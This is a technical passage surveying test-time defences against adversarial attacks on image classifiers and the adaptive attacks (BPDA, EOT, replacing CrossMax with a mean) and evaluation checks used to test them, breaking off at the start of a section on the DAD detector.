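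There is fairly good evidence that the small gain from TTE is real and not a result of gradient masking, although all of it comes from the method's inventors. If masking explained the gain, it should shrink when the attack runs longer. Pérez and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by varying the number of steps of AutoAttack's targeted PGD. The model scored 49.92% alone and 52.11% with TTE after five steps, and 48.69% and 51.40% after 100 steps, so the gap didn't shrink. Both versions fell to practically zero with a budget of 64/255, which also counts against masking. Finally, the gradient-based attacks were more effective against TTE than AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack, and masking tends to produce the opposite pattern.

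### Why some gain survives, and when it turns into a loss

A short calculation shows why averaging can help even against an attacker who knows every copy. Take one particular wrong class, and let *m*ᵢ(*δ*) be the margin on copy *i*, the amount by which the right class outscores the wrong one when the attacker adds *δ* to the image. The ensemble's margin is the mean of these margins. For any set of copies,

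min over *δ* of [ mean of *m*ᵢ(*δ*) ] ≥ mean of [ min over *δ* of *m*ᵢ(*δ*) ]

On the right, the attacker may pick a separate perturbation for every copy, while on the left one perturbation has to serve for all of them, which can never help the attacker. The two sides are equal if the same perturbation is the worst for every copy. If the copies' worst perturbations conflict, the ensemble gains some margin. This extra margin changes the outcome only for images that the attacker could barely push across the decision boundary, which is consistent with a gain of only two points.

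The right-hand side averages over the copies, so a copy that the model handles badly lowers the whole bound. Pérez and colleagues saw this when they added blurred copies to TRADES, which had not been trained on blurred images. Robust accuracy fell by between 2.90 and 7.40 points, depending on the strength of the blur. They also trained a version of TRADES without the usual random crops. It scored 48.64% alone, and adding between one and four cropped copies reduced this to between 41.39% and 47.04%.

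They concluded that TTE helps if and only if the test-time transformations match those in training, but one of their experiments contradicts the "only if". A TRADES model trained without mirrored images still improved from 46.29% to 50.19% when they added the mirror image at test time. Mirrored photographs look natural enough that the model can handle them. A defender who doesn't know how a model was trained can therefore add a mirror image with some confidence, but should test crops first.

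The position of the crop matters too. Of the 81 crops, those shifted by one pixel did best when the model saw only the crop, sometimes better than the original image. When the model saw the crop together with the original, larger shifts helped more, though not the most extreme ones. This fits the inequality, since a nearly identical copy shares its worst perturbation with the original. Using more crops didn't reliably help; with TRADES, for example, one crop gained 0.24 points, three gained 0.52 and four gained 0.23.

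### Averaging features instead of scores

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moves the averaging inside the network, to the features computed from shifted copies of the image. Features are a grid of numbers that describe what is visible at each location, and the network computes its answer from them. The term "stochastic resonance" comes from signal processing, where it means adding noise to a weak signal so that a coarse detector can register it. Several of the same researchers had used the idea in *Sub-token ViT Embedding via Stochastic Resonance Transformers* (2023) to obtain finer-grained features, with no defensive purpose.

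The method shifts the image by a whole number of pixels, runs the first part of the network on it, and shifts the resulting features back by the same distance. It repeats this for all the shifts, averages the features, and runs the rest of the network once on the average:

*φ̂*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ⁻¹( *φ*( *g*ᵢ(*x*) ) ), with *N* = (2*d* + 1)²

Here *g*ᵢ is a shift, *g*ᵢ⁻¹ is the shift back, *φ* is the first part of the network and *d* is the largest shift in pixels. The shifts run from −*d* to *d* both horizontally and vertically, so *d* = 1 gives 9 copies, *d* = 2 gives 25 and *d* = 3 gives 49. Despite its name, this version is not random. Shifting the features back aligns the horse's ear across the copies, so the shifts don't blur the average.

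Lao and colleagues describe TTE as a special case in which the averaging happens only at the output. Averaging earlier saves computation, because the later layers run only once, and it can also work better. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 8.51% without the defence, 16.91% when they averaged after the first layer, 24.88% after the second block of layers and 21.76% after the third. They attribute the drop after the third block to deeper features depending less directly on position, so shifting them back aligns them less well.

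### The one-over-root-*N* argument

The case for averaging many copies resembles the case for repeating a noisy measurement. Let *v*ᵢ be the change that the adversarial perturbation causes in the features of copy *i*, after the shift back. The mean squared size of the averaged change is

E‖(1/*N*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢ‖² = (1/*N*²) [ Σᵢ E‖*v*ᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩ ]

The first sum adds up the sizes of the individual changes, and the second adds up their overlaps, which are positive when two copies' features change in similar directions. If the overlaps are negligible and the changes are all about the same size, the average change is typically 1/√*N* of that size. Averaging nine copies would then reduce the change to a third, and averaging 49 would reduce it to a seventh.

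An attacker knows how the defender will combine the copies and chooses the perturbation accordingly, whereas ordinary measurement errors don't depend on how the measurements will be combined. Suppose there are nine copies, each with a clean margin of 1. An attack on the original view lowers its margin by 3 but lowers the other eight by only 0.5 each, because those copies are shifted. The mean margin is then about 0.22. A second attack targets the mean and lowers every margin by 1.2, which brings the mean to -0.2.

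| | Original view | Each of the other eight | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack on the original view | −2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Attack on the mean | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The first attack easily fools the base model but not the ensemble. The second does much less damage to the original view, 1.2 instead of 3, yet it makes the ensemble choose the wrong class. This second attack violates the assumption that the overlaps are negligible. When all nine copies change in the same way, their average changes by the same amount, so adding more copies that also change that way wouldn't help. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can find such a perturbation within the budget.

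In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lao and colleagues attacked ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet with 100 steps of PGD, using gradients through all the shifts, and measured how strongly the changes in different copies correlated. The average correlation was 0.09 after the first layer and between 0.21 and 0.41 in the later ones. They read this as support for the averaging argument because the values are far from 1, but add that a full check would have to compare the two sums directly.

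A rough version of that check is possible. If all the changes have the same size and the average correlation *ρ* stands in for the overlaps, the damage that remains is √(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*) of that in a single copy:

| Average correlation | 9 copies | 25 copies | 49 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ideal case) | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.09 (lowest measured) | 44% | 36% | 33% |
| 0.41 (highest measured) | 69% | 66% | 65% |
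| 1 (all copies change alike) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even at the lowest measured correlation, the overlaps among 49 copies add up to about four times the first sum, so they aren't negligible. Averaging still removes part of the damage, but at the higher correlations, using more than nine copies helps little. The formula describes an average over images and the perturbations made for them, and it treats the network as roughly linear near each image. It therefore doesn't show that averaging protects against the worst perturbation for a particular image.

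Correlated changes also cause problems for ensembles that treat agreement between copies as a sign of a trustworthy prediction. SAFER, the method in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), compares the original image with several randomly altered copies. The alterations to each copy must include a blur or another filter that weakens fine detail. Agreement is useful evidence if the attacker targeted only the original image, but an attack that moves the original and all the copies towards the same wrong class would also produce agreement.

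### Latent averaging under attack

In their main test, Lao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD-100 in the table is PGD with 100 steps. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack they tried, which were FGSM, PGD with two different step counts, and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

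| Defence | Clean | PGD-100 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.02% | 46.37% | 45.90% |
| TTE | 85.25% | 51.65% | 50.60% |
| Latent ensemble, defence-unaware attack | 84.93% | 55.17% | 53.68% |
| Latent ensemble, adaptive attack | 84.93% | 52.39% | 50.95% |

Under PGD-100, averaging gains 8.8 points over the base model if the attacker doesn't know about it and 6.0 points if the attacker does, so about two thirds of the gain survived this adaptive attack. TTE's gain of 5.3 points in the same table is larger than any that Pérez and colleagues found for an adversarially trained model when they ran AutoAttack on the full ensemble. That difference would make sense if the perturbations in this table came from the base model alone. In that case, the fair comparison for TTE is with the 55.17% result, not the adaptive one.

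Lao and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for the adaptive case. Their own attacks may not be much weaker than AutoAttack, at least against ordinary models. When they tested the TRADES model that appears in the study by Pérez and colleagues, it scored 53.38% under the combined attacks and 53.11% under AutoAttack. The two sets of attacks may agree less closely on the averaged system. The shifts are fixed and differentiable, so AutoAttack could run directly on that system, though it would need more computation. Until someone does this, six points is an upper estimate from one small network. The comparison also has no adaptive results for the other two base models, TRADES and MART.

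The improvements are much larger on models without adversarial training. With 49 copies, an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions, went from 0.03% to 65.38% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. On ImageNet at the same budget, ViT-Small went from 4.51% to 25.77%. Lao and colleagues don't label either result as adaptive. The 65.38% is higher than the AutoAttack score of any model in the TTE table, all of which had adversarial training. It would be very surprising for an ordinary network to score that high under an attack on the complete system. Much more likely, the score reflects how poorly perturbations made for one view work on 49 shifted ones.

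Lao and colleagues also argue that the computing demands of adaptive attacks are themselves a form of protection. For one ImageNet-sized picture and 49 copies, their attack on ResNet-50 needed 10.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 346 megabytes for the undefended network, and they call such attacks impractical on standard hardware. But many graphics cards have more than 10.6 gigabytes, and the attacker doesn't need to hold all the copies in memory at once. The attacker can compute the averaged features, find the gradient with respect to them, and pass that gradient back through one copy at a time, adding up the results. This gives the same gradient in a fraction of the memory, though it takes longer. For the defender, going from one copy to 49 raised the time per image modestly, from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds on an older graphics card.

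### Beyond classification

The method can be used for tasks that need an answer at every pixel because it shifts the features back. Averaging the outputs of shifted copies without this step would mix up locations. Lao and colleagues tried the method on several such tasks.

The largest improvement came in stereo matching, which estimates distance from two side-by-side photographs by measuring how far each point moves between them. PGD against the ordinary network, with a budget of 0.005, raised the mean error to 63.97 pixels, and averaging over 25 copies reduced it by 72%, to 17.98. Adding random noise to the input, a simpler method, reduced the error further at this budget, to 11.06. The latent ensemble did better than random noise at the two larger budgets, but its errors were 45 and 78 pixels, too large for practical use.

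Semantic segmentation assigns a class to each pixel and is usually scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255, the defence raised this score from 0.47% to 9.06%, and at 8/255 from 0.40% to 2.30%. In depth estimation from a single photograph, it reduced the error from 0.645 to 0.564, compared with 0.396 on clean images. For optical flow, which tracks motion between video frames, it recovered at most 29.2% of the lost accuracy. The method extends easily to these tasks, but it left most of the lost accuracy unrecovered in all of them except stereo matching at small attack budgets.

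### Ensembles with retrained members

TTE and the latent ensemble show different copies to the same model, which may explain why one perturbation can affect them all. Separately trained models might differ more. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) builds ensembles of such models, with 72 members for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 22 for CIFAR-100. Each member applies one transformation, such as rotation, filtering or compression, and has its own network trained on images transformed in that way. The ensemble then takes a vote or averages the outputs. ATHENA needs the training data and one training run per member, so it is not a test-time defence in the sense used here, but it can help test whether diversity solves the problem.

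Meng and colleagues tested ensembles on attacks crafted against the undefended model. Ensembles that mixed different types of transformation made fewer errors in most cases than those that used only shifts or only rotations, especially on CIFAR-100. Larger ensembles also tended to do better.

Meng and colleagues' white-box tests included a greedy attack, which perturbs the image to fool one member, checks which others are also fooled, and then targets a member that still answers correctly. It stops when it has fooled enough members or when the length of the perturbation, relative to that of the image, reaches a limit. With a limit of 0.05, roughly what a budget of 8/255 allows, the vote was wrong on only 7.4% of 500 CIFAR-100 images. With a limit of 0.275, it was wrong on 71.8%. Meng and colleagues stress that these images were visibly distorted and took 34 seconds each to make, 170 times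 as long as an attack on the undefended model. But that time is no obstacle for an attacker who prepares images in advance. The low figure at the smaller limit is also weak evidence of robustness, because the attack used single FGSM steps against one member at a time and on average fooled only about one member in 22.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined an ensemble of this design on MNIST. They separated 14 reversible transformations (shifts, flips and quarter-turns) from 58 irreversible ones such as blurring and compression. PGD perturbations computed against one of the reversible members fooled the others about 60% of the time on average, so the members' weaknesses were not independent, even though each had its own weights and was trained on differently transformed images. The rate was highest, at 77%, for perturbations computed against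 the member trained on digits shifted to the top left.

An attack that combined perturbations from all 14 reversible members was even more effective. It reduced the accuracy of their majority vote from 99.70% on clean images to 15.32% with a plain average, and to 16.65% when it gave more weight to the perturbations that transferred best. Carlini-Wagner perturbations had hardly transferred from one member to another, but combining them also substantially reduced accuracy.

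Ensembles of irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy under PGD, at least ten points more than ensembles of reversible ones, and adding members made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the limited robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations rather than the number of members. However, they computed the perturbations for this comparison on a separate, ordinary model, because they believed that an attacker couldn't carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation. The 50% was therefore measured against an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence, and an adaptive attack using BPDA could remove some or all of the advantage.

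## How is an adaptive white-box attack built against an ensemble of transformations?

An attacker who knows how an ensemble works can attack all of it at once, but some of its parts may hinder the attack. A rounding step has no useful gradient, a random step gives a different gradient each time, and some rules for combining the members' answers ignore most of the members. Each problem has a standard remedy. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) is the best documented use of these remedies against an ensemble. It attacks a defence with a reported robust accuracy close to the CIFAR-10 record.

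### The target: a multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, based their defence on the human eye, which never sees an object in just one still, sharp frame. Their classifier receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide). The defence enlarges the smaller versions back to 32 pixels and stacks all four into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. It also shifts each version by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and adds random noise with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, several times the usual attack budget of 0.031.

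The second part of the defence takes a vote among predictions from the network's layers. An ordinary network predicts a class only from its last layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small classifier to every layer because they had noticed that a perturbation aimed at the final output barely affects the earlier layers. If an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most of the intermediate layers still predict "dog". Perturbations aimed at an early layer likewise had little effect on the middle and late ones.

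This defence uses training data. It replaces the network's first and last layers, fine-tunes the whole network on CIFAR's training images and then trains the layer classifiers on the same images. But it needs no adversarial training and has the structure of a transformation ensemble, so the attack on it is a good guide to attacking ensembles that use no training data.

The votes go through a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one overconfident layer from deciding the result. It has three steps:

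1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest of the remaining scores, and predict the class for which this is largest.

(When the members are separate networks of similar quality, the last step takes the median instead.) Suppose that four layers score a picture of a horse, and that an attack has thoroughly fooled layer D:

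| | Horse | Deer | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer B | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer C | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer D | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

A plain average predicts "ship" because of one layer. After the two subtractions, the scores look like this:

| | Horse | Deer | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Layer B | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Layer C | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer D | −11 | −9 | 0 |
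| Third-highest | 0 | −1 | −3 |

CrossMax predicts "horse". Raising layer D's score for "ship" from 12 to 20 would not change the bottom row, so the attacker has to raise the "ship" score in more layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such ensembles and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The records at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%, both from adversarially trained models. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, so its standard error is four percentage points.

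The 48% also depends on the counting method. Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained it by feeding the attacked images back to the model. AutoAttack's own tally, in the same table, was 37.32%, probably because AutoAttack counts a randomised model's first mistake as final. The defence was ahead of the CIFAR-100 record at 48% but behind it at 37.32%.

### Differentiating through the whole system

The attacker starts by writing the defended system as a single function. For the multi-resolution ensemble this is

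*F*(*x*) = *C*( *h*₁(*s*(*x*, *r*)), …, *h*ₗ(*s*(*x*, *r*)) )

where *s* builds the stack of four versions using the random draw *r*, each *h* gives one layer's scores, and *C* is CrossMax. Standard software can then trace the gradient back from the final scores to the pixels of the original image. A pixel in the 4-pixel-wide version is a blend of an area about 8 pixels across, so its gradient spreads back over that area. Shifting, adding noise and changing the contrast pass the gradient on just as easily.

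*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends including every preprocessing step in this function and keeping everything else simple. It describes successful attacks on thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with some adaptive attack. The new attacks were consistently simpler than the inventors' own, and were usually plain gradient descent with a better choice of loss.

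### BPDA: a substitute for a step without a gradient

Some transformations block the gradient. Reducing bit depth to 3 bits, for example, maps the colour values 87, 88 and 89 all to 73. The derivative of the rounding step is therefore zero, so plain PGD computes a gradient of zero for this pixel, as if changing it had no effect on the loss.

BPDA gets around this by treating the two halves of a gradient computation differently. On the forward pass, from the image to the loss, the attacker runs the real defence, rounding included. On the backward pass, from the loss to the pixels, the attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a step *g* that leaves the image roughly as it was, the simplest substitute is to pretend that *g* does nothing, which gives

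gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) at *x* ≈ gradient of *f* at the point *g*(*x*)

The attacker computes the model's gradient at the rounded image and uses it to update the original image. If that gradient points towards a brighter pixel, PGD with steps of two levels moves the value from 88 to 90 and then to 92. At 92, the rounded value jumps from 73 to 109.

The attack should use the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became many times weaker or failed, because it was optimising against the substitute instead of the real transformation. BPDA also needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are only approximate.

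Athalye and colleagues tested BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). The inventors' attack had left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of the hard switch from one to zero, left 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves on its own. That model had trained on perturbations from the weak attack, so it did not become robust to strong ones.

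None of the steps in the multi-resolution ensemble strictly needs BPDA. Its obstacles are the random draws and CrossMax.

### EOT: averaging the gradient over random draws

For a defence with random draws *r*, the attacker wants to raise the loss on average, since the next draw is unknown. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇ₓ E[ *L*(*f*ᵣ(*x*), *y*) ] = E[ ∇ₓ *L*(*f*ᵣ(*x*), *y*) ] ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇ₓ *L*(*f*ᵣᵢ(*x*), *y*)

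At every PGD step, the attacker runs the defence *n* times with new draws, averages the *n* gradients and moves the image once.

The number of draws averaged, *n*, matters because PGD uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Suppose the true average for some pixel is 0.1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then gives the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 25 draws 69%, and the average of 100 draws 84%. Gao and colleagues found that, for random resizing, taking many small steps with one draw each can have a similar effect to averaging.

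The attack's strength depends just as much on what the attacker averages. Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, is a randomised ensemble that blends the incoming image with 15 randomly chosen images of other classes and averages the model's scores on the blends. The inventors' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was weak because averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. An attack that averaged the gradients within each step left 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the base model without the defence.

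### Replacing the combining rule with a mean

CrossMax has a gradient almost everywhere, but it isn't very useful. In the example above, the final score for "ship" is the −3 from layer A, so a small change in layer B, C or D doesn't affect it. The final score for "horse" is exactly 0 and stays 0 as long as three layers rank "horse" first, so its gradient is zero. Of the twelve scores in the table, only layer A's scores for "horse" and "ship" affect the difference between the final scores of those two classes.

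PGD will therefore work on layer A. Once it has pushed that layer's score for "ship" above 2, layer C holds the third-highest score and the gradient switches to layer C. The attack keeps switching layers and may undo its earlier progress. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this "cat-and-mouse" behaviour as a strength of the rule, but it may only make adversarial examples harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain mean while they searched for the perturbation, so every layer contributed to the gradient at every step. They then transferred the resulting images to the real defence, with CrossMax restored, and counted how many it classified correctly. Unlike BPDA, this attack also uses the substitute on the forward pass, so the attacker learns only at the end whether the perturbation works on the real defence.

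A perturbation that fools the mean is not guaranteed to fool CrossMax, as the example shows when only layer D's output shifts. The attack relies on pushing the loss well beyond the point where the mean's prediction changes, so that the outputs of most layers shift too.

The same method had worked before on EMPIR, a defence in which three networks of different numerical precision take a majority vote. The attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas EMPIR's inventors had reported 13.5% at a budget three times as large. The attack's designers knew that the average can disagree with the vote, since two networks can outvote a very confident third, but they tried it first because it was easy, and it worked well enough.

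### Tuning the attack, and what was left

The remaining choices can decide the result. They are which loss to maximise, how many steps to take, how large the steps should be, and how far from the original image the random starting point may lie. One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions, initially kept 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Three restarts per image reduced it to 7%. PGD failed on the last few images, but a different kind of attack succeeded by starting from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moving back towards the original.

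Zhang and colleagues applied all these measures to the multi-resolution ensemble. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a perturbation budget of 8/255, taken from the February 2025 revision of their paper.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Longer PGD | 54.0% |
| Transfer from the version with a mean | 32.6% |
| With EOT | 27.5% |
| With further tuning | 11.3% |
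| Best of both attacks | 10.9% |

Replacing CrossMax lowered robust accuracy by 21 points, the largest single drop. Tuning lowered it by another 16, and EOT by only about five. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes were made, so the small drop from EOT doesn't mean that EOT is unimportant in general. On CIFAR-100, the full attack reduced robust accuracy from about 48% to about 14%.

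These figures come from only 100 images per dataset. The paper's ± values measure variation over ten runs on the same images, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of images. For a measured accuracy of 10.9%, the standard error is about three points and the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 19%. For 14%, the interval is about 9% to 22%. The fall from 61.8% is far larger than this sampling error, but the difference between 11.3% and 10.9% is much too small to interpret.

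About 11% is still more than an ordinary network keeps, but far below the 75% of the best adversarially trained models.

### How to tell that the gradients are misleading

Before building a stronger attack, it helps to know whether the current one is failing because of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss as they changed an image's pixels in different directions. For a model that PGD can attack easily, this surface is fairly smooth, so the gradient at one point is a good guide to the loss a few steps away. For the multi-resolution ensemble, the surface was full of spikes. There the gradient describes only the nearest spike, and an attack that follows it gets stuck early.

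They also used a test from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which checks the attack instead of the defence. It works like a unit test in programming, where a developer runs a piece of code on a problem with a known answer. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep the defended network as it is, except for the last layer.
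2. Make many slightly perturbed versions of the image well inside the budget, and one or more right at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it puts the original and the inner versions in one class and the versions at the edge in the other.
4. Run the attack on this new classifier, starting from the original image.

The tester has planted an adversarial input at the edge of the budget, so an attack that can't find any is too weak for this network. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at a success rate of 95%. They also run a random search with a similar number of tries, because a test that random guessing can pass doesn't measure the attack's strength.

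On the multi-resolution ensemble, the attack succeeded in only 60% of cases. If it misses 40% of the adversarial inputs known to exist, a robust accuracy of 50% or 60% under that attack is very weak evidence of robustness.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published evaluations, and eleven failed. In one of them, the original attack succeeded only 4% of the time. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the attack was optimising against a network that kept changing. Freezing the statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

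Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The test missed a flaw in one evaluation, where the attack worked properly but was aimed away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, and so sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. A failed test is also weak evidence about the defence, since four of the improved attacks in the study failed it but still broke their targets.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was very unlikely. When they replaced the third step of CrossMax with a mean, in an ensemble with light adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that masked gradients would have led to a much steeper fall. But both versions kept the random noise and the two subtractions, so any masking these caused would have inflated both numbers. The experiment also attacked each version separately, so it didn't test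 whether a perturbation found on the easier version would fool the harder one, and the defence turned out to be weak against this kind of attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it make sense to people, an argument Zhang and colleagues thought might be even more persuasive. Attacks on most networks look like noise, but following this network's gradient from a plain grey image towards "apple" produces a recognisable apple. The drop to about 11% is strong evidence against using this as a test of robustness. Gradients can produce meaningful pictures over hundreds of large steps and still guide an attack poorly within a budget of 8/255.

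### The bug in the first version

The first version of the attack, from November 2024, wrongly reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes how he could not reproduce the result with his own code, which tracked the size of every perturbation, and then found the reason in the attackers' code.

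The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each of which kept every colour value within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each later round mistakenly started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total allowed change grew with every round. Fort measured perturbations of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds they could reach 160/255, more than half the colour range, and the changes were plainly visible.

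Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the error in an email on 10 December 2024, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later. In the revised version, one script creates and saves the attacked images and a separate script checks them. The second script shares no code with the attack, so mistakes in the attack code can't carry over to it. It only has to load each saved image alongside the original from the dataset, confirm that no pixel value differs by more than 8/255, and run the defence on the saved image.

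The correction changed the result from "no robustness" to "little robustness". The original claim still didn't hold, since attacks of the permitted size eliminated most of the reported 62% and 48%.

Fort maintains that the defence is stronger than even the revised figures indicate. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small demonstration model from a public notebook. Fort ran a correctly bounded attack on a larger version that uses all 54 layers of the network, and it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this result preliminary, and it is well below the 48% in the original paper.

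Fort adds that some successful attacks may not be failures of the model. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house the model classified as a road and a sea it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same ones as the model. This fits the finding by Bartoldson and colleagues that about one perturbation in ten changes what people see. But two selected images and a short list of answers can't show how often attacks change what people see, and this would have to happen very often to explain a drop of 50 points.

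Bugs can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes an error in the evaluation code for a defence published at a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. The defence paper's own figures already showed that the attack had gone wrong.

### Checks that apply to any defence

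*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist based on this kind of experience. Several of the checks are comparisons whose outcome is known in advance, so a different result points to a fault in the attack. Athalye and colleagues had used some of these checks a year earlier as warning signs of masked gradients.

| Check | What a working attack should show |
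|---|---|
| Compare one large step with many small ones | Many steps do better |
| Compare with an attack that uses no gradients | The gradient attack does better, on nearly every image |
| Try 10,000 or more random perturbations per image | They find nothing that the attack missed |
| Raise the budget | Success rises with it |
| Remove the budget | The attack always succeeds |
| Double the number of steps | Success stays the same |

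Removing the perturbation budget is an especially easy way to check an attack. A budget of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy levels off above chance as the budget grows, the attack is broken.

For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking with the randomness switched off, using the same random draw every time. If the attack still fails, it has some other problem that EOT won't fix. Once it works, the tester can bring the randomness back gradually. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attacks without gradients tend to do badly against randomised models, so the comparison in the second row of the table is less informative for these defences.

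Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, as Lao and colleagues did. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% accuracy. The combined accuracy is also 60% if they fool the same images, but 20% if they fool entirely different ones. Reporting the attacks separately would hide this difference. The last row of Zhang and colleagues' results combines attacks this way, though it hardly changed the accuracy.

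The number of steps an attack needs depends on the defence. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also suggest testing any new attack on a defence already known to be broken, because it is easy to design an attack that doesn't work on any defence.

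They ask readers not to follow the list mechanically, because a worthless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences don't. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* goes further, reporting that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of its targets and that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The multi-resolution ensemble supports this, since AutoAttack's version for randomised models, the natural automatic choice, overstated the ensemble's robust accuracy by about 50 points.

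## Can a defence learn to detect and repair attacks from unlabelled test inputs?

A transformation ensemble alters clean and attacked inputs in the same way, so a strong transformation lowers accuracy on all images. A defence that could detect attacked inputs would need to alter only those. DAD, a data-free defence by Nayak and colleagues, adapts a detector from an unrelated dataset to the incoming images. It applies a filter to the images it flags as attacked and passes the rest to the base model unchanged.

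### A detector borrowed from another dataset

The detector's only input is the base model's output scores, so it can work only if attacks leave similar traces in the scores of different models. Nayak and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on an unrelated labelled dataset, in most experiments TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.
2. Attack that classifier with PGD to produce attacked images.
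3. Train a small network of three layers to tell from the classifier's scores whether an image is clean or attacked.
4. Attach this small network to the base model and adapt it to the unlabelled test inputs.

The last step is an example of source-free domain adaptation, which moves a trained model to new data without going back to the data it first learned from. A defender who obtains a ready-made detector can therefore skip the first three steps. During adaptation, the base model and the detector's final layer stay fixed, and the detector's other layers change to minimise

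*L* = *L*(entropy) − 0.8 · *L*(diversity) + 0.3 · *L*(pseudo-label)

The entropy term measures how uncertain the detector's predictions are, averaged over the images. An image's entropy is highest when the detector gives it a 50% chance of having been attacked, and zero when the detector gives 0% or 100%. Minimising the term pushes these probabilities towards 0% or 100%, but a detector that gave every image a 0% chance would also minimise it.

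The diversity term prevents that. It is the entropy of the *average* prediction over all images. Because the term has a minus sign, training raises this entropy, which pushes the average prediction towards half clean and half attacked.

A detector could still make confident, balanced predictions but misclassify many images. The pseudo-label term is meant to prevent this by giving similar images the same provisional label. The method computes a centre for each class, weighting every image by its predicted score for that class. It gives each image the label of the nearer centre, updates the centres and labels much as in k-means clustering, and then penalises predictions that disagree with the labels. This helps if clean and attacked images form separate clusters, but otherwise the provisional labels will be wrong too.

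### Choosing how much of the image to keep

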